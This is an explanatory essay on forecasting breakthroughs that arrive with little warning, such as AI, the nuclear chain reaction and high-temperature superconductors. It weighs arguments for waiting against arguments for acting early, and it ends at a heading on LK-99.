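# Breakthroughs that arrive without warning: how to forecast them and how much priority to give them

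## What it means for a breakthrough to arrive without warning

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which technologies will work, when they will arrive and what they will change. Governments, armies, companies and research funders rely on it to decide what to prepare for. It works best when a technology advances in steps that outsiders can count, as when engineers improve a battery a little every year, and worst for sudden-jump technologies, whose key step, if it comes, would come with little visible progress beforehand. These are also called "jack in the box" technologies.

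Suppose a planner in a science ministry has enough staff to work on only one of two technologies. The first is whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Nobody is near doing this, but people can say what remains to be done. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the work required, drawing on more than 3,500 hours of research and discussions with over 50 researchers. The second is a material that superconducts, or carries current without loss, at room temperature and ordinary pressure. It has no prototype and no list of remaining steps. Each year the planner can check the brain project against its list to see whether the gap is closing, but the evidence on the superconductor might look much the same fifty years before its discovery as a month before. Planners could treat that lack of information as a reason either to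 drop the subject or to start with it.

The National Research Council's *Human Performance Modification* (2012), an American review of technologies for enhancing human abilities, similarly distinguishes two kinds of development. Exploratory development starts from basic science and finds its product later. It can easily take more than 20 years, with unpredictable results. For example, scientists pioneered the physics behind a method for packing more data onto hard disks by heating the surface locally in the 1970s and 1980s, and laboratories showed in 1995 and 2005 that it could work for recording, but the review still projected completion only in 2014 or 2015. The other kind starts from a known use and assembles mostly existing parts. It takes about 2 to 10 years and is easier to predict. One team designed a better windscreen-washer nozzle this way in under three years. The review recommends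 expecting most applications within a fifteen-year horizon to come from assembly. That is sensible advice about what will probably happen, but it is less helpful to someone worried about the improbable case, and exploratory work can produce the biggest surprises, according to the review.

### The terms

The planner's list is a research tree, the known sequence of intermediate results that researchers must reach before a technology works. A proof of concept is the first demonstration, even a crude one, that the technology works. The hard-disk case shows how many years of work can remain after that. With a sudden-jump technology, the worry is that most of the work might already be done by the first demonstration. In his 2013 slides *What if we succeed*, Anders Sandberg called brain emulation the tortoise and artificial intelligence (AI) the hare, and described fields dominated by ideas as unpredictable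 by nature. Laboratories can't budget for new ideas the way they can for more brain scans.

The hazard rate is the chance that a breakthrough happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. A reader's comment on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates a constant hazard rate with someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. They expect to need twenty rolls at the start, and they still expect to need twenty more just before the roll that shows the one. Their estimate is correct each time, and no amount of care would have told them that the one was about to come up.

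Knowing the steps to a breakthrough, as in a research tree, shifts its probability from the near years to later ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, the economist Robin Hanson points out that if a field has taken decades to get halfway, it is much less likely to finish in the next five years than a constant rate would suggest. If the steps are unknown, the probability stays spread out, and estimating the rate is a separate statistical problem.

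A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of performance that would have taken many years at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly capable as a person) measures the jump's size in those years. This takes some judgement about how to extend the old trend. The size of a jump also doesn't show how surprising it was. For example, a ship twice as long as any before it breaks the record on the day it launches, but people could have watched it being built. A technology with no earlier version may have no past trend to compare it with.

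Warning time runs from the first clear sign that a technology is coming to its first serious effects. Preparation time is how long it takes to put defences, rules or institutions in place. Whether a warning is long enough depends on the preparation time. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, says that a major American weapons programme now commonly takes about two decades from concept to first operational use, after ten or more years of foundational science. Five years' warning might be plenty for rewriting a regulation but would be nearly useless for a programme like that.

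### Possible, when, and with what warning

People who argue about technologies whose arrival can't be dated often confuse three questions: whether the technology is possible, when it will arrive, and whether there will be warning. Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others.

A forecaster can be right that a technology is possible and still not know when it will arrive. Gwern Branwen's essay *Timing Technology* revisits a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab and finds that its visions of networks and pocket computers were remarkably accurate about what would come but poor about when. Enthusiasts foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before the hardware was good enough. Because the essay draws heavily on ideas that eventually worked, it cannot show how often confident claims that something is possible turn out right, but it does show that even a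 correct claim is little help in predicting the date. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* similarly observes that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first test was six years away.

A technology can also give plenty of notice even when its arrival date is very hard to predict. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, written for the effective altruism movement, describes the arrival date of advanced nanotechnology as extremely uncertain, and gives a guess of 1–2% for the chance that it arrives by 2040, even if no transformative AI comes first. But it also describes a long period of development with clear warning signs as likely.

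A breakthrough can surprise some people after others have known about it for years. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a report on the US Army's research, sorts technology surprises into four types: rare unanticipated breakthroughs, the unveiling of something a rival built in secret, faster progress than expected, and the clever reuse of existing equipment. Its example of a rare breakthrough is the stealth aircraft, which is not a perfect fit. American engineers worked on it in a classified programme from the 1970s, so insiders had years of notice while the Soviet air defences had very little, even though the theory behind it came from a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024) draws a related distinction among new combinations of technologies, between "suspense" innovations, which were predictable before anyone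 made them, and "surprise" innovations, which nobody expected.

The combinations that matter most for planning look like this:

| Example | Is it possible? | When? | Would there be warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better windscreen-washer nozzle | Yes | Within a few years | Yes |
| Whole brain emulation | Not yet shown | Unknown | Yes, step by step |
| Advanced nanotechnology | Disputed | Unknown | Probably years of it |
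| Stealth aircraft, as seen from Moscow in the 1970s | Yes | Unknown to Moscow | Very little |
| A room-temperature superconductor at ordinary pressure | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps none |

The dispute over nanotechnology is about atomically precise manufacturing, the idea of building objects with control over where each atom goes. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that the chemist Richard Smalley, the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society all criticised the work of its main proponent, Eric Drexler, who says they misunderstood it. Without settling that dispute, a planner could reasonably conclude that there would be warning signs before the technology arrived, but could not conclude the same about the superconductor.

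### What "we cannot say when" claims

"Not soon" means that a breakthrough is very unlikely in the coming years, and whoever says it ought to know which steps are missing. "Any day now" means that the breakthrough will probably come in those years, which requires knowing that few steps remain. "We cannot say when" means that the probability is spread across near and distant years, because nobody knows how many steps there are.

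In conversation, people easily confuse the last of these with one of the others. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay about AI, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a policy maker who finally understands a spread-out forecast, in which the event could come next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord worries that officials will pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider "no eruption" credible.

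People can also make this error honestly. Yudkowsky recounts that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky argues that people often say "fifty years" because they can't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty. One famous miss can't show how common such misses are, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that people have also said "decades" and been right. But if his explanation is correct, such estimates are weak evidence of whether a breakthrough is near or far.

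### Set it aside, start now, or watch

AI is the subject of the fullest arguments about what to do about a technology when no one can predict its arrival date, though most of the reasoning would also apply to a new material or weapon.

Hanson argues for setting such a technology aside until a path to it appears. For most things, he says, one should "wait until they show themselves in a substantial form", because people will know more later and resources spent now won't be available then. In his 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he adds that controlling a system has usually depended on detailed knowledge of how it does concrete tasks, and that money invested today will buy more analysis once those details exist. He asks his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction, and to consider what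 they could usefully have written down. He also thinks early alarm may do harm, because a public that has heard years of warnings about nothing may ignore the problem when it is real.

Governments often wait to respond to new technology, whether or not anyone has argued for waiting. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026) describes technology policy as largely reactive, with governments adjusting funding and rules only once a technology's course is visible and others have secured the early advantages. Waiting has drawbacks even when a technology arrives slowly. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes a trade-off between acting early, when nobody knows what the effects will be, and acting later, when the effects are known but the technology is entrenched and hard to change.

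The opposite view gives the technology higher priority, because there may be no later chance to start. Hanson, though not a supporter of this view, lays out its reasoning. If the technology appears all at once, fully formed and too late to influence, people can act only beforehand, and since nobody knows when it will appear, they have to act now. Ord similarly argues that the uncertainty about AI will probably last until events are upon us, when only knee-jerk responses are possible. In a later interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he adds that people learned to live with cars and guns by first encountering weaker versions, and that a sudden jump could skip the small, survivable failures that teach a society what to regulate.

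Hanson and his opponents agree about what follows from a sudden arrival but disagree about how likely one is. Hanson thinks that innovation consists mostly of small improvements, with a few large ones now and then, and that even a big insight usually needs many small ones before it works. He says evidence of unusually "lumpy" progress would change his mind.

They also differ over whether early work accomplishes anything, which suddenness alone does not settle. If the only time to act is before anyone understands the problem, people in the year 1000 still could not do anything useful. Yudkowsky answers that most people who say nothing can be done have not tried to find out. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that if astronomers spotted an alien fleet due in thirty years, nobody would put off thinking about it until year twenty-nine. Yudkowsky adds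 that anyone who did want to wait should be able to produce a schedule for starting each piece of work. That demand is harder to dismiss than the fleet example, which is weaker than it seems because the fleet's arrival date is known.

A middle course that takes fewer resources is to keep a few people watching and act when they see something. A comment on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* suggests that, for any problem that will eventually need work, a few people should track it now and be ready to tell everyone else if they see signs of it coming. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) proposed a larger effort for the American defence and intelligence agencies, in which a continually revised forecasting system was meant to give them more time to plan. It warned that extrapolating steady progress or asking experts for a consensus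 would miss the technologies that matter most here, often because few experts expected them to mature when they did. The system was therefore meant to collect "wild cards", unlikely but scientifically plausible ideas with large effects, from a wide range of sources, including science fiction and online games.

Watching for a breakthrough helps only if the warning leaves enough time to prepare and somebody acts on it. The National Academies report compares good monitoring to a smoke alarm, which gives an organisation time to react before the full shock. Yudkowsky argues that there will be no such alarm for AI. He cites a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Five of eight groups of three did nothing about it. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference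 responded only 10% of the time. He says smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing bell, but when a bell rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Early signs of a breakthrough are more like the smoke. One reader of his essay replied that people also leave because they have practised since childhood, which suggests that an office watching for breakthroughs should decide beforehand which sign will count and rehearse its response.

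## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945

By the early 1900s physicists knew that atoms hold an enormous amount of energy. For three decades scientists argued about whether anyone could release it, but none of them could say what the next step was. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects their forecasts. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would certainly release this energy, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. Two years later the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane guessed that it would happen after travel to the Moon. Robert Millikan, the physicist who led Caltech, trusted that the creator had made the world foolproof.

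### From "moonshine" to fission

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was "talking moonshine". He had good reason. An atom's nucleus is made of protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The year before, two of his Cambridge colleagues, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (an electron volt is a tiny unit of energy used for single particles). But nuclei are small and repel protons, so only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. At a million electron volts per proton, the process used roughly six million times as much energy as it released.

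Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that the idea came to him as he crossed a street. A nucleus does not repel a neutron. If some element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, those two could split two more nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, he told the story twice with slightly different details, so the exact day is uncertain. He applied for a patent the following March.

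Such a chain grows if each split causes, on average, more than one other, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. If each split releases 2.5 neutrons, at least 40% of them have to hit and split another nucleus to keep the chain going. If each split causes two more, eighty doublings turn one split into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. Some neutrons always escape through the surface, but a bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so there is a critical mass above which the chain keeps going. Szilard had the idea of a critical mass in 1934, but he knew of no element that could sustain the chain.

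In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split the uranium nucleus without realizing it. They were firing neutrons at one element after another, and when they reached uranium, the heaviest element known, several new kinds of radioactivity appeared. The products gave off electrons. A nucleus that does this moves up one place in the periodic table, so the group seemed to have made elements heavier than uranium. From 1935 to 1938, chemists in Berlin and Paris tried to identify as many as sixteen of these products and attributed ten of them to new heavy elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. In forty years of experiments, physicists had never seen a nucleus emit anything bigger than an alpha particle, which is two protons and two neutrons.

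In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, were checking a product they took for radium. The standard method was to extract it together with barium, which is chemically similar, and then separate the two. The radioactivity stayed with the barium. Barium is only a little over half as heavy as uranium, and the chemists were so unsure what the result meant that their paper left open the possibility of a string of coincidences.

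Hahn wrote to his former collaborator Lise Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, and over Christmas she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out an explanation. A heavy nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid. An extra neutron can make it wobble until it stretches and forms a waist, and then the positive charges at the two ends push each other apart. Frisch named this process fission. He and Meitner calculated that each split would release about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for an energetic chemical reaction.

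### A path appears in 1939

Nobody could have drawn up a research tree for the bomb before that December, because its first item was a process nobody knew existed. Optimists had mostly been counting on improvements to known methods, so an observer who tracked the efficiency of particle accelerators would have been tracking the wrong thing. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of releasing nuclear energy seemed.

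Once physicists knew about fission, they could list most of what they needed to find out: whether a splitting uranium nucleus released neutrons and how many, which kind of uranium was splitting, how much of it they would need, and whether anyone could collect that much. Laboratories already had the equipment to start. Frisch detected the fragments on 13 January 1939, a team at Columbia University did so on 25 January, and laboratories in Washington and Baltimore followed three days later. John Dunning, of the Columbia team, wrote in his notebook on 26 January that released neutrons would make a self-sustaining reaction possible. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first argued that fission was impossible. When he saw the evidence, he suggested within minutes that neutrons should come out too, and he was soon talking about bombs.

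In March, groups in New York and Paris found the neutrons. They estimated between 2 and 3.5 per fission; the right figure is about 2.5. Bohr had meanwhile suggested that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of the natural metal. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. One option was to separate out the uranium-235, which is very hard because the two forms are chemically the same. Another was to use natural uranium and slow the neutrons down, since slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Fermi and Szilard, by then both in New York, thought water could slow them until George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that it would absorb too many. Szilard switched to graphite that summer.

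Scientists who could list the steps could still badly misjudge how hard each one would be. In April 1939 Bohr told colleagues that separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would "take the entire efforts of a country". Others thought that a bomb would need tons of uranium. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both by then in Birmingham, estimated the critical mass of pure uranium-235 at a few kilograms. The correct figure for a bare sphere is about fifty kilograms, but a country at war could imagine producing either amount. Their estimate revived the British project and then a faltering American one.

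On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started, controlled and stopped a chain reaction in a pile of graphite bricks and natural uranium. The reactor also provided a second way to make a bomb, because uranium-238 that has absorbed a neutron decays in two steps into plutonium, which splits easily and which chemists can separate by ordinary methods. The first bomb, tested in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, used plutonium, and the one dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later used uranium-235.

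### How much warning, and for whom

The warning time was anything from nearly twelve years to nothing at all, depending on where the count starts and who is counting.

| Signal | Date | Time to the first test | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of a neutron chain reaction | September 1933 | 11 years 10 months | Szilard and the people he told |
| Unexplained radioactivity from uranium | 1934 | About 11 years | Any nuclear physicist, but almost all misread it |
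| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | Just under 6 years 7 months | A few scientists, then newspaper readers by late January |
| Neutrons from fission | March 1939 | 6 years 4 months | Readers of journals and newspapers |
| Frisch-Peierls estimate | Spring 1940 | A little over 5 years | British officials and scientists, later American ones |
| First reactor | December 1942 | 2 years 7 months | People inside the project |

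The first two rows count as warnings only on a generous reading. Szilard knew of no material that would make his idea work, and the Rome results were only later recognized as a sign of fission. If a warning has to be clear without hindsight, it began with the discovery of fission, and for about a year it was remarkably public. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic bombs were conceivable. A Washington newspaper reported fission on its front page on 28 January, though it said the discovery had no significance yet as a source of power. By May a *New York Times* writer was describing a crater that would swallow the city.

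Governments also heard about the research. On 29 April 1939, a week after the Paris group published its neutron count, a conference convened by the German education ministry decided to secure all the uranium in the country. British ministers were trying to buy up Belgian uranium that week. But when war began in September, Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought a bomb could not be made.

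Szilard asked physicists in several countries to withhold their neutron results, but the arrangement collapsed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Self-censorship took hold in the United States only in mid-1940. After that, outsiders could see almost nothing, although the work was moving faster than ever, so a careful newspaper reader probably knew more about the prospects for a bomb in 1939 than in 1944. Secrecy hid the critical mass, the reactor and the factories, but the basic possibility was already known, and the Soviet leadership learned of both the German and the American efforts.

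The Americans who were warned were slow to act. Fermi briefed naval and army officers in March 1939, with little result. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted, is dated 2 August, but the economist who was to deliver it waited until 11 October for a good moment. Roosevelt then set up a committee, which early in 1940 obtained $6,000 for research on a project that eventually cost $2 billion.

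### What Szilard's early start achieved

Between 1933 and 1938, Szilard looked for work he could do at once, as advocates of early action recommend for a technology whose arrival nobody can date. He left a record of that work.

Szilard's favourite candidate was beryllium. The published mass of helium was slightly too low, which made beryllium look heavier than the pieces it could break into. It therefore seemed that beryllium should release energy and a neutron if slightly disturbed. Szilard pressed the physicist Patrick Blackett to get a large block and test it, and Blackett told him that he might have better luck with such fantastic ideas in Russia. The physicist Hans Bethe later found the mistake, and beryllium is stable.

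Szilard's patent set out the general idea of a neutron chain reaction, but the reactions it described depended on clusters of neutrons bound together, which nobody had shown to exist. His first application named uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy, but he left that passage out of the final version. Because he feared the idea might lead to bombs, he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret until 1949. The secrecy protected very little, because Dunning and the Russian theorist Lev Landau had been thinking along the same lines. Landau remarked in 1934 that anyone who found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons would be "all set".

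Szilard's best plan, though a tedious one, was to hire someone to test all ninety-two elements one by one, which he estimated would cost £2,000. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The search would have reached uranium and might have revealed the extra neutrons several years early. That may not have been good for the world, since Germany could have learned of them well before the war.

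In the summer of 1934 a London hospital let Szilard use its idle radium. He and T. A. Chalmers, a physicist there, showed that radium's gamma rays knock slow neutrons out of beryllium. Szilard later studied indium, which showed more kinds of radioactivity than it should have. In 1938 he found an explanation that didn't involve a chain reaction, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent. That same month, Hahn and Strassmann were finding barium in their samples. Five weeks after sending his letter, Szilard cabled London to ignore it.

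The five years did prepare Szilard. When he heard about fission, he saw at once that the fragments would have excess neutrons, because heavy nuclei contain a larger share of neutrons than medium-weight ones. He borrowed $2,000 to rent radium, sent to England for a block of beryllium, and with his colleague Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. Fermi, whose own experiment was not working well, then borrowed the source. But Szilard's head start advanced the physics by weeks at most. Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently, Oppenheimer needed only minutes to see the possibility, and the Paris group's results appeared in print on 18 March.

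Szilard's head start probably mattered more outside the laboratory. He was among the first to press for secrecy and government attention, and he had been thinking about both since 1934. Even here it is hard to know how much difference he made, because Badash and colleagues think a bomb project was likely without Einstein's letter. His efforts took only one man's time, some patent applications and a few months of borrowed equipment, and they delayed his move into biology until 1946. They also hurt his standing somewhat, since Rutherford threw him out of his office after hearing an early, unworkable version of the scheme.

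### What the case proves about experts

Yudkowsky and Ord both use these episodes to argue that a confident expert denial is weak evidence about whether a breakthrough is near. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky notes that Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky adds that timing depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else is worse placed to judge than Fermi was. By late 1942 Fermi could see how to do it, while physicists outside the project may well have thought it was fifty years away. 80,000 Hours' *#72*, an interview with Ord, pairs Fermi's remark with Wilbur Wright's guess that flight was fifty years away.

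Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020) accepts much of their conclusion but argues that these cases support it less clearly than they seem to. Several of his points start from Ord's own footnotes.

Aird suggests that Rutherford may not have meant what he said and may have been steering people away from a dangerous idea. There is some evidence for this, since around 1930 Rutherford privately told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But he was also dismissive in private, where he had no need to mislead the public. He assured an old friend that he slept soundly at night, and he complained about Szilard's proposal to the first person he met in the corridor. A listener later told Web of Stories that Rutherford's scorn went on for twenty minutes or more. Rutherford was probably sincere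 about accelerators and less sure about neutrons. In 1936 he said publicly that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could produce them with little energy.

Aird also points out that Rutherford's speech provoked Szilard's idea, which makes the timing less of a coincidence. One reader replied that this makes forecasting look even harder, since Rutherford could hardly have known that his dismissal would prompt someone to work on the problem, and Aird partly agreed. Both give too much weight to Szilard's idea coming the day after the speech. Szilard did not yet know of an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and Rutherford's statement, which he had limited to the means and knowledge of the time, stayed true for another five years.

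Fermi's forecast is harder to judge. Early in 1939 Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the possibility of a chain reaction should stay secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When the two went to ask him why, he called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10%. Rabi objected that a patient whose doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying from pneumonia would not call that remote. Aird observes that events a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so Fermi's estimate may not have been wrong. Nobody can tell without a fair sample of his other predictions.

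One reader answered that people who heard only "remote" would have been misled as badly as by a wrong forecast. Aird replied that one can ask for a number, as Rabi did. The reader's stronger point was that the figure hardly matters, because four years before the reactor even Fermi lacked most of the information needed to settle whether it was possible. That is true, but the conversation took place after the discovery of fission, and Fermi was already setting up the experiment that would change his mind within weeks.

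*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, conflates 1933 and 1939, so that Fermi seems to be rejecting the very idea of a chain reaction. It asks what physical argument he could have had, and accuses his defenders of inventing the argument that the Earth would already have exploded if such chains were possible. But Frisch made a version of this argument in 1939, when he reasoned that the existence of uranium deposits showed that there were too few neutrons for a chain reaction. He was wrong, because engineers can arrange uranium in ways that nature doesn't, but he was a good physicist and found the argument convincing at the time.

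The expectations of physicists in general are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than a single quotation. According to Badash and colleagues, many physicists saw in 1939 that a bomb was conceivable but assumed that the next generation would build it, if anyone did. It was built within six years, so they were right about the possibility and badly wrong about the date.

Aird's most serious objection is that a few famous misses are weak evidence of how often experts fail, because people who look for misses will find a handful whether experts are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Yudkowsky and Ord drew on the same few stories, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has used some of them too. Aird wonders whether the repeated use of such untidy examples means that clear ones are scarce. Wright's remark, for instance, was private, and he reported it himself seven years later.

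Some readers thought Aird was asking too much of the evidence. One argued that a few cases can teach a lot to someone who starts out knowing almost nothing, and Aird agreed, provided that the cases are typical. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reasoned that if nuclear weapons and aircraft both caught nearly everyone by surprise, and history contains only about a hundred technologies as important, then the chance that the next one will be a surprise is at least 2%, even if someone picked those two examples because they were surprises. This lower bound is uncertain because it assumes that both really were surprises. For a better estimate, Kokotajlo suggested listing technologies that broke sharply with past trends, without regard to who foresaw them, and then checking how many had surprised the experts of the day.

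## High-temperature superconductors and the false alarm of 2023

Below a certain temperature, called its critical temperature, a superconductor loses all its electrical resistance and pushes magnetic fields out of its interior (the Meissner effect). Hospital scanners and particle accelerators already use superconducting magnets, but these have to stay extremely cold. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Smash Superconductivity Record at Normal Pressure*, the physicist Ching-Wu Chu says that the grid loses about 8% of the electricity it carries. Cables that superconducted without cooling could save much of that.

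Physicists give critical temperatures in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero at −273 °C. A warm room is at about 298 K.

### The jump of 1986 and 1987

The first known superconductor was mercury, at 4.2 K, in 1911. By 1973 the record was about 23 K, so it had risen by roughly 0.3 K a year. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer had meanwhile explained the effect in 1957, in what physicists call BCS theory. An electron moving through a crystal draws the positively charged atoms around it slightly together, and this patch of extra charge attracts a second electron. The two form a pair, and all the pairs move in step, so the crystal can't slow them down one at a time. Heat destroys this order. In its simplest form, the theory gives the critical temperature as

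T ≈ 1.13 × θ × e^(−1/λ)

where θ measures how fast the atoms vibrate, expressed as a temperature, and λ measures how strongly the vibrations bind the electrons. If θ is 300 K, a λ of 0.3 gives about 12 K and a λ of 0.4 gives about 28 K. Nothing in the formula stops λ from rising further, but physicists expected a crystal with much stronger binding to rearrange itself first. As Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, recounts, they took the theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K.

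Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, were looking for stronger binding. Müller suspected they might find it in certain metal oxides, whose electrons strongly distort the crystal around them. Most oxides are insulators, so this was an odd place to look, and they spent more than two years on nickel compounds without success. Late in 1985 Bednorz read a French paper about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. In January 1986 the resistance of one of their samples began to drop steeply around 35 K. Their article, published that September, had the word "possible" in its title and did not yet include evidence of the Meissner effect.

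A group in Tokyo confirmed the result before the end of the year. Chu's group in Houston noticed that squeezing the material raised its critical temperature. With colleagues in Alabama, they replaced the lanthanum with yttrium, a smaller atom, to compress the crystal from within, and in January 1987 they reached 93 K. Nitrogen boils at 77 K, so cheap liquid nitrogen could now replace expensive liquid helium as the coolant. By 1988 related copper oxides, known as cuprates, had reached about 125 K.

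At the old rate of progress, it would have taken more than 200 years to cover the 70 K between the 1973 record and Chu's material. Grace, whose survey counts the jump among ten large ones in technology, points out that the first cuprate was not far above the earlier trend and was surprising mainly because of what it was made of. Anyone who followed only the record temperature would have had little reason to react in 1986. Physicists who understood how strange a superconducting ceramic was had about four months' warning, from September to January. Practical effects came much more slowly, because cuprates are brittle and hard to make into wire.

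### From blind search to a partly visible path

Müller's hunch led to the cuprates, though perhaps for the wrong reason, since most physicists now doubt that vibrations alone bind the electrons in these materials. The hydrides, compounds of hydrogen with other elements, do seem to follow BCS theory. Hydrogen is the lightest element and vibrates fastest, so θ can be several times higher than in an ordinary metal, as long as enormous pressure holds the crystal together. Researchers can therefore use the theory to calculate which hydrides should superconduct before anyone makes them.

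*Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (2026) traces this approach to a calcium hydride that theorists predicted in 2012 and two teams made a decade later. Theorists also predicted the lanthanum-scandium hydride before anyone made it. According to *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System at High-pressure Conditions* (2025), it superconducts at the temperature of a warm room, but only at around two million times atmospheric pressure. Researchers have not yet made direct magnetic measurements at such pressures. The supposed limit of 30 K was therefore wrong even for materials that the 1957 theory describes well.

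| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Pressure | What led researchers to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | Ordinary | Testing metals at newly reachable temperatures |
| 1973 | Niobium-germanium film | About 23 K | Ordinary | Improving a known family |
| 1986 | Lanthanum barium copper oxide | About 35 K | Ordinary | A hunch about oxides |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide | 93 K | Ordinary | Swapping one element for another |
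| 1993 | A mercury-based cuprate | 133 K | Ordinary | Trying more cuprates |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | Up to 260 K | 1.9 million atmospheres | Calculation |
| 2025 | Lanthanum scandium hydride | 298 K | About two million atmospheres | Calculation |
| 2026 | The 1993 cuprate, after squeezing | 151 K | Ordinary | A new treatment for a known material |

The record at ordinary pressure stood for more than thirty years after 1993, until Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) raised it by 18 K in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. Chu was the senior scientist on this work too. The group squeezed crystals about a tenth of a millimetre across to between 100,000 and 300,000 atmospheres, cooled them to 4.2 K and then released the pressure suddenly. The crystals kept most of the increase in critical temperature, and one that superconducted at 158 K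 under pressure still did so at 151 K without it. But the state is fragile, and one sample's critical temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after the group let it warm to room temperature.

Researchers have also begun to use AI to search for superconductors. Montien (2026), in *The search for room-temperature superconductors just got a huge boost*, reports that it helped to find two new ones. According to a newsletter from AI For All, a machine-learning model cut a vast number of element combinations to a shortlist, quantum calculations tested the shortlist, and Rice University made the most promising compounds and confirmed that they superconduct. The consortium behind the work wants a room-temperature superconductor by 2033, on about 2.7 million euros, according to The Synthesis AI's *The Lattice*. That date is a target, and nobody has a list of steps for reaching it. Han, Gao and colleagues,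 in *HTSC-2025*, observe that most AI tools for predicting critical temperatures are claimed to be remarkably accurate, but that the field has lacked an accepted benchmark for comparing them. A model trained on known superconductors might also do badly on an unfamiliar family, as the cuprates were in 1986.

Theorists still can't provide the kind of guidance for cuprates that they provide for hydrides. Much of the argument concerns the pseudogap, a range of energies in which a cuprate's electrons have unusually few states available. In October 2026, McRae's *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* described evidence that the pseudogap may compete with superconductivity rather than foster it. In separate work, a Dutch and German team linked the pseudogap to the pairing of electrons. The team concluded that the pairs are strong enough but lose their ability to move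 in step at higher temperatures, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Strong electron pairs offer new hope for room-temperature superconductivity*. One of the team's leaders, Ingmar Swart, says in Cadena 3's *Un avance en superconductividad podría acercar la electricidad sin resistencia* that without understanding these materials nobody can search systematically for one that works at room temperature. Theory can therefore guide the search for hydrides that superconduct under pressure, but it offers little guidance toward the material that would change the electricity grid.

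### LK-99, week by week

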